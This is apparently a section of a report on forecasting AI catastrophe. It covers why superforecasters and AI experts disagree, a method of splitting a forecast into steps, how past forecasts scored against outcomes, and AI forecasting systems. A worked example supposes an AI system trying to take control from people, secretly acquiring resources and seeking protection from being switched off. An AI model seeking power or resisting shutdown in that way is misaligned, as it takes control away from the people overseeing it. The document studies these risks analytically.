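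Both sides expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

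The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

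These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That seems right, but the size of the disagreement also depends on which outcomes are counted. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times the sceptics' for the wider set of outcomes by that date. Many sceptics evidently think AI could do terrible damage this century without wiping out humanity.

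The near-agreement over 1,000 years is harder to interpret. Nobody has ever checked a forecast over such a long period. Two people could also both say 30% while one imagines extinction and the other imagines a world where people survive but are miserable.

### Six possible explanations

People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and probably more likely to join a study about them, as the large share of effective altruists among the XPT's experts suggests. Personality may also play a part. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers of their report suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But superforecasters selected themselves too, and a person who finds good evidence of a danger has a reason to work on it, so self-selection doesn't show that the experts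 are wrong.

Another explanation is that superforecasters start with how often similar things have happened, and AI has never killed a large share of humanity. Sceptics in the collaboration stressed that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that her side instead listed what would have to go right to avoid one. These two approaches can give very different probabilities. If catastrophe requires five steps that each have a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. If survival requires five steps that each have an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe.

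Past frequencies don't settle which list to use. The concerned group had its own precedent, the many large mammals that humans drove to extinction when they arrived. The superforecasters also didn't simply extrapolate from the past. Humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years suggests, on its own, an extinction risk well below 0.1% per century, but the XPT's superforecasters put the total risk by 2100 at 1%.

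The superforecasters' slower timelines for AI progress don't fully explain why they put extinction risk lower than the experts did. XPT participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and the median AI specialist 46%, though only five specialists answered. By 2100 the figures were 75% and 87%, a difference too small to account for an eightfold gap in extinction risk by the same date. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters even expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Disagreement about the time between human-level AI and AI that could overpower humanity is probably a better explanation. The XPT didn't include a question about this, but Astral Codex Ten's guess is that superforecasters gave only about an even chance that AGI would lead to superintelligence this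 century.

Superforecasters may also have known too little about AI. McCluskey could easily see how someone who followed AI through news headlines would notice 75 years of broken promises and expect more of the same. In the collaboration, however, the sceptics had weeks of reading and access to specialists, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Greater knowledge should also have given the XPT's experts an advantage on questions that resolved early, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

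The groups also seem to have different expectations of society. Sceptics argued that people would notice dangerous AI and act in time. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used because of deliberate decisions, high costs or some other obstacle. The three concerned participants who became less worried when politicians reacted to GPT-4 are further evidence that expectations of society affect how worried people are about AI.

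The sceptics expected less regulation than the concerned group on one question and more on another. They gave a 10% chance that the US government would require testing before release by 2030, while the concerned group gave 80%. On a broader question about AI regulation, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 50% compared with 36%. They may think that fewer rules will be needed, or that the rules will work better.

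Finally, the groups may mean different things by "caused by AI", as some of LEAP's experts seemed to, but this can't be the main source of disagreement in the collaboration. Everyone there had the same rule, which counted AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. The gap was still very large, and it was widest where the wording was least ambiguous. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would *intentionally* cause extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of 17. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't test how people read "caused by AI", and different readings could matter more in surveys with looser wording.

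The evidence is strongest for differences in what people treat as normal, how much they trust theoretical arguments, and how quickly they expect capable AI to become dominant. But nobody has measured how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### Finding the step where two forecasts separate

Organisers can get closer to such a measurement by splitting the estimate into steps:

1. Ask each panellist for an overall probability before showing them any steps.
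2. Describe a chain of events that leads to the outcome, with each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.
3. Ask for a probability at every step.
4. Multiply each person's answers and compare the result with their overall probability.
5. Put one person's answers into the other's chain, one at a time, to see which makes the most difference.

The steps need careful wording. Astral Codex Ten suggested three for extinction: human-level AI arrives by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. The last two overlap, according to the post. An early AI might want to kill everyone but be far too weak, and if the question covers only the first AI able to do it, success is already part of the definition.

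Suppose an AI specialist, Nadia, and a superforecaster, Omar, forecast an AI catastrophe by 2100. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Nadia | Omar | Omar's total if he used Nadia's answer for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at almost all mental work | 90% | 80% | 0.9% |
| If so, an AI system tries to take control from people | 40% | 10% | 3.2% |
| If it tries, people fail to stop it | 50% | 20% | 2% |
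| If they fail, more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 60% | 50% | 1% |
| All four steps | 10.8% | 0.8% | |

Nadia's total is 13.5 times Omar's. If Omar adopted Nadia's view of how fast AI is improving, his total would rise only from 0.8% to 0.9%. Their most important disagreement is about whether AI would try to take control, where Nadia's estimate is four times Omar's. On whether people could stop it, Nadia's estimate is only two and a half times Omar's, though the gap is 30 percentage points on both questions.

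Now suppose Nadia initially gave an overall probability of 12% and Omar gave 2%. The four-step chain leaves 1.2 percentage points of each estimate unexplained. When the organisers ask why, both say they were also thinking of terrorists who use a less capable AI to design a virus. They agree about this part of the risk, which makes up more than half of Omar's total.

The organisers can then examine the step about taking control. Nadia might argue that money, computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI would seek them. Omar might reply that this is only a theory, and that most possible goals give an AI no reason to fight people. The organisers could ask both how they would answer this step if, by 2030, tests found a leading AI system secretly acquiring resources without instructions to do so. If Omar's answer rose from 10% to 30% and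 Nadia's from 40% to 45%, with their other answers unchanged, their totals would become 2.4% and 12.2%, and the ratio between them would fall from 13.5 to about 5.

It is important to do this for individuals, because multiplying a group's median answers can give a product that nobody in the group believes. The number of steps can also distort the result, because people who are unsure tend to give middling answers, and each extra one makes the product smaller. Organisers could check for this by giving a random half of each panel a chain of steps that leads to survival instead. If the two halves arrived at very different risks, part of the disagreement would come from how people set up the problem, as Teshi suspected, and not from what they believe about AI.

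## Scoring the two groups against what happened

Months of argument didn't show which group judges AI better, but some of the forecasts can now be checked. Most of these are about how well AI would do on tests, and most were too low.

### Hypermind and the MATH test

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests for AI) by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's own research group had published, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in short videos and objects in pictures altered to fool it. Two more questions were about how much computing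 power different countries and organisations would use. Each question had a prize fund of $5,000 spread over the four dates, with larger payments for the later ones.

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The crowd forecast 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd forecast 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tail of the crowd's distribution, so the forecasts were too confident as well as too low. The forecasters did better on the other two tests. Progress on videos was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on altered pictures was somewhat slower.

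The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of timing. The researchers who reached 50.3% published their result on the day of the deadline. The record until then was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. It would still have underestimated what AI could do, though, because a system that could solve half the problems already existed.

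Hypermind's cap on how wide a forecast could be may partly explain these misses. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, wrote in his notes on MMLU that the cap was strangely low. He later estimated about a 40% chance that a more flexible form would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. On MATH he hadn't used all the width the form allowed, and he was about 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with a more flexible form. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 on a form with no cap. AI's score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

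The forecasters could probably have done better. One reader of the results pointed out that hardly anyone had tried to build a system for MATH by 2021, so the low early scores were weak evidence of how hard it would be. On an older language test called Lambada, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who had collected a few such cases would have allowed for a much higher score on MATH.

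### The second year and a ranking

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus users gave similar forecasts but expected slightly more progress.

Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH this time. Its range was narrower than Steinhardt's but still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was again far outside the crowd's range. When Steinhardt published his forecasts, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, and he pointed out that combining two existing methods would give about 74%. The question stayed open for another month, but the crowd's final forecast was still much too low.

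He also tried to assess the XPT's participants, who had forecast the scores for 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Since the 2024 results weren't in yet, he used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in. There should be a 5% chance of a result above a good forecaster's 95th percentile. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The figures for the AI experts were 15% and 30%. By this measure, both groups had been too cautious, the superforecasters more so. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 had been only 55%, apparently because many of them hadn't noticed or hadn't had time to take in that the record had just jumped to 50%.

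Steinhardt ranked Metaculus users and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind's forecasters. The ranking is rough because he was judging himself, he had only two tests, and the XPT forecasts hadn't resolved yet. The comparison changed his mind about experts. A year earlier he had guessed, mostly from casual conversations, that a typical AI researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. He now thought that experts forecast much better when they have to write down a probability distribution and can win some money.

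A participant in both exercises thought Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI. He added that the form plotted the current record, which may have pulled less informed forecasters towards it. He had skipped the MMLU question because he learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. Other people with early access to new systems presumably have to do the same, so a panel may lack the information that would most improve its forecasts.

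### Thirty-eight questions from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
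| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though they too thought each one unlikely.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, and the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters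 had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they did worse where technology moved fast and better where it moved slowly. The two groups may have tied overall because these results offset each other. Superforecasters don't always expect less change. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. But their forecasts of the economy and of catastrophe do fit the pattern, which raises the question of whether AI risk is more like mathematics tests, where progress was fast, or hydrogen, where it was slow.

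Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But neither group beat either of two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Organisers could compute both rules for every suitable question with very little effort, and an official who has paid for a panel should want to see whether it beats them.

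### Scoring the olympiad forecast by hand

The olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1, and the Brier scores are

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84.

Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. They are also fairly close together, although one group thought the event almost four times as likely as the other did. Another common rule, the log penalty, separates them more clearly. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

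superforecasters: −ln 0.023 = 3.77

experts: −ln 0.086 = 2.45.

A lower log penalty is also better, and an answer of 50% would have received 0.69. A Brier score on this scale can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who said 0.1% would have scored 1.00, hardly worse than the superforecasters. Her log penalty would have been 6.91, which makes the log penalty better suited to small probabilities. But the penalty for an answer of 0% would have been infinite, so one careless zero can make a forecaster's average infinite too.

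The gap of 1.32 between the two penalties corresponds to a ratio of about 3.7 (e^1.32), which is the experts' 8.6% divided by the superforecasters' 2.3%. If an official had no idea beforehand which group understood AI progress better, and treated their forecasts as two rival theories, she should favour the experts' theory by 3.7 to 1 based on the olympiad result alone.

### Four results or one

She could do the same with the other three questions and multiply the ratios:

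2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = about 65.

The odds of 65 to 1 are less decisive than they look, because multiplying across the four results is valid only if they are independent given each theory, and they aren't. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all measure what language models and similar systems can do, and better models and heavier investment raised the scores on all of them over the same few years. If research had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have won on all four and looked just as superior.

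At the other extreme, the four results might amount to a single one. The fair ratio is then their geometric mean, about 2.8 to 1, and the truth is somewhere between 2.8 and 65. Statisticians often estimate how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of observations and *r* is the correlation between them. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the answer is about 1.2. Adding a fifth mathematics test would barely change that. Questions about robots, energy use or court cases would add much more, because a group could be right about those and wrong about mathematics.

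The choice of subject matters for the same reason. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on the one test that measured how easily AI can be fooled. An exercise consisting of such tests might have made the more cautious group look more accurate.

### Forecasts for 2025

Not every group of forecasters was too cautious. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. AI Digest, a website, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result such as extinction.

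| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
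| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column shows calibration. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should contain the result. They came close to that on most of the AI tests and did much better than Hypermind's crowd in 2022, but only about a third of the forecasters gave a range.

The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The survey had given them an out-of-date revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. They were probably more excited about AI than almost any other group, yet they failed to predict half of its commercial growth and overestimated how much the public would worry.

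One question was closer to the risks that governments ask about. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as medium. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise to high during the year, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a beginner real help with such a weapon.

### Overtaken by late 2026

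LEAP's panel began forecasting in mid-2025, and AI progress has already exceeded its forecasts on several questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what happened over 18 months. Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel. The table combines his figures with medians from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

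| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on very hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
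| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, at 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI nearly reached his 2030 figure more than three years early.

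Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders said would take six months generally took six to 18. This weakens the case for ignoring their forecasts because they profit from excitement about AI. Todd also credits *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers found extreme, because events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

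A list of overtaken forecasts is bound to exaggerate how wrong a panel was. If LEAP's median forecasts for 2030 were balanced, half of the quantities would end up above the forecast and half below. By 2026, a few quantities might already have passed their forecasts, but no forecast could be shown to be too high until 2030. A count of failures in 2026 would therefore include only forecasts that were too low. The FrontierMath result has this problem, and the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have much less of it.

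Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. The errors are mostly about what AI can do and how much its makers earn from it.

The superforecasters may have learned from this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, they expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts expected. The groups' accuracy in 2022 may therefore not be a good guide to which is more accurate now.

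### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts' forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter above 81% and a tenth at 10% or less.

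Those who gave low probabilities argued that the problems need new concepts, and that AI could only apply known techniques. Many also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25), which gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. One solved problem is very little evidence for a rate, but the experts' forecasts of AI's contribution by 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to these figures, as if mathematics would continue at much the same pace.

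In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), after several independent checking programs had confirmed it and two more had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

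LEAP's question is still formally open because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which responded to the proof in early December in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute won't award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Some panellists had given very low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. But LEAP's criteria don't require a prize, so the answer could become "yes" long before the institute awards one.

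If it does so by the end of 2027, the median expert's Brier scores will be 0.81 for the first date, 0.64 for the second and 0.16 for the third. The third score looks good, but it would have been the same if the proof had arrived in 2039. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in the middle of 2038, more than eleven years too late. Other forecasts were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

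All this is strong evidence that people who study AI can badly misjudge how fast it will progress. It isn't evidence for either of LEAP's two panels over the other, because they gave nearly the same forecast.

### From 2026 to 2100

An official with a superforecaster's 2% and an expert's 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would like to use this record to choose between them, and there is some reason to do so. Forecasting skill carries over at least partly from one subject and year to another, as the superforecasters showed in the IARPA tournament. Someone who has repeatedly misjudged how fast AI improves should also be less sure of any conclusion that depends on slow improvement. In the XPT, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and that reason for being less worried now looks weak. If officials ignored track records, they would have to choose by reputation, and there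 is even less reason to think reputation predicts accuracy.

In a rough test using the XPT, participants' accuracy had little relation to their views on long-run risk. The institute divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI found something similar in the survey for 2025, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later.

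Neither result proves that short-run skill is useless for 2100. They mean that accurate forecasters disagree about the long run as much as inaccurate ones do, so picking out the accurate ones doesn't produce an answer. Luck also hides real connections. If lasting skill explains only a quarter of the differences in people's scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as

0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1,

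which is hard to tell from zero among 169 people. The test is good evidence against a strong link and says little about a weak one.

A more serious objection is that the record shows only how well people predicted the speed of AI progress, and different expectations about that speed don't explain most of the disagreement about extinction. No benchmark result has tested whether a capable AI would try to take control or whether people could stop it. The cautious forecasters correctly predicted that growth and employment would hardly change by now, which is the nearest thing to a test of how society responds.

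Even an official who believes that accuracy on the resolved questions carries over completely to long-run forecasts wouldn't change her estimate much. If she weights the two groups equally, her estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 7.1%, the average of the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% in the XPT. Favouring the experts by 3 to 1, roughly what the four AI questions justify if they count as one, gives 9.5%. The reading of the record most generous to the experts, 65 to 1, gives 11.9%. That is 1.7 times the equal-weight estimate, while the two groups' own estimates differ by a factor of almost six. The case against carrying accuracy over seems stronger, so equal weights are a reasonable default, with less trust in any individual forecast that assumes slow AI progress.

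The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters' log penalty will be 4.61 and the experts' 2.41. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09. The superforecasters would therefore need about 26 questions like this to resolve "no" to make up for what they would lose to the experts on one that resolved "yes". The institute also plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters at this range hold different views about extinction, which the first 38 questions were too short-range to show.

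## Adding AI forecasters to the panel

By mid-2026, AI systems could predict near-term events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and far more cheaply. An organiser can therefore add an AI panel to the two human ones, as Hypermind did with its own AI system in the OECD exercise. But governments mostly want to know about rare or distant events, and nobody has tested AI forecasters on those.

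### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a program that takes it through a fixed routine. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a simple version, which the site runs with dozens of different models:

1. The program searches the news for the topic of the question.
2. It gives the model the question, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and today's date.
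3. The model writes down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, and one way that each answer could come about.
4. The model gives a probability.
5. The program gets five forecasts in this way and combines them.

Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly, so it should give extra weight to the status quo.

Commercial systems do more research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from Cassi AI. The system splits the question into smaller ones, writes its own searches and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

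Many developers adjust the result afterwards. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, correcting the bots' usual over- or underconfidence improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, 38% also capped how close to 0% or 100% a forecast could go, which limits the scoring penalty if the model misreads a question.

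In *The Forecasting Machine*, Hypermind justifies its product of the same name by arguing that there are far too few trained forecasters for everything worth forecasting.

### Close to the best people

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower scores are better). The institute expected AI systems to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

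They did so by July. Cassi's system came first among the AI entries, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between it and the superforecasters. The same was true of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. By October, Harford reports, the best AI system scored 68.8 on the test's index and the typical superforecaster scored 68.9. Answering 50% to every question scores 50 on this index and perfect foresight scores 100, so both are still far from perfect.

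The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which bots compete with hundreds of people. In the summer of 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems finished first and second, and no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes a Metaculus engineer who advised similar caution about the 2025 contest because it had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs.

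Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. It recruits ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site and picks ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions. In the spring of 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus takes the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions and scores the difference as

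100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals an average lead of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the bots gave the true outcome 50%, a lead of that size would mean that the professionals gave it 50.13%. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points, equivalent to 61% against 50%.

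A non-significant result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring comparison, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the margin of error ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc. disputes the way the Forecasting Research Institute presented its July result. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters and loses business if clients believe that AI can forecast just as well, but its objections still deserve an answer.

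The first is that the comparison is out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems answer new questions and keep improving. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

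The company also doubts that the questions resemble those its clients ask. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Those from the sites and markets should require more judgement, but they include questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

An AI system can do well on those market questions by copying the market price. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line*, a forum analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. This matters for an exercise on AI because most questions about 2050 have no busy market, so a system that depends on prices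 would have nothing to copy.

Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have beaten the market on US interest rates. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score on that one decision was better by less than 0.01, which is very little evidence. The company's claim that Metaculus's professionals always win "by a large margin" was true of the earlier comparisons, but not of the two from 2026.

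Metaculus's test avoids most of these problems because the professionals are current, work together and keep their forecasts hidden from the bots. Neither test covers updating, which gives good human forecasters much of their advantage. Metaculus scores only one forecast per question. Parity between AI and human forecasters seems well supported for short questions answered once, but broader claims of parity are still guesses.

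### Cheaper forecasts, and more of them

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, with 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8. If all of LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters complete a survey, their fees come to about $62,000, or more than $10,000 per question.

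At that price, organisers no longer have to choose a handful of questions. The OECD's expert group listed 59 benefits and risks. Forecasting each of them for three dates under three scenarios would take 531 forecasts and cost about $4,200. Repeating the set monthly for a year would cost about $51,000, still less than the fees for one full LEAP survey. Human forecasters couldn't repeat the set every month. A director of RAND's forecasting programme, whom the Guild of Scientific Troubadours also quotes, said they would need months just for a first answer to all of RAND's questions.

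Frequent forecast updates are hard to interpret because developers keep replacing the models. If the probability of a major cyberattack rises from 4% to 6% in the month when a new model arrives, an official can't tell whether the world has become more dangerous or the new model just tends to give higher probabilities. The organisers should run both versions for a month, and if the old one still gives 4%, the rise came from the change of model.

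Somebody also has to write and check all those questions. Bots sometimes treat an open question as already resolved and give a near-certain answer. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. A person checking 531 forecasts could easily miss such a mistake, though they would probably notice it if there were only six.

### Where the record runs out

**Conditional questions.** Most of those 531 forecasts would depend on a scenario. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

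Questions about cause and effect are harder still, because nobody can rerun the real world with one thing changed. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. An AI system could also make a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is an arms race. No human panel would make that many forecasts, but nobody has shown that the AI system's forecasts would be any good.

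**Tiny probabilities.** Suppose one system gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Even if the second is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, so the results may not show which system is better. Comparison is even harder if a system has a minimum probability it can give. A system that couldn't go below 1% would put human extinction from AI by 2030 at 10,000 times the XPT superforecasters' median, so organisers should ask about any minimum before buying forecasts.

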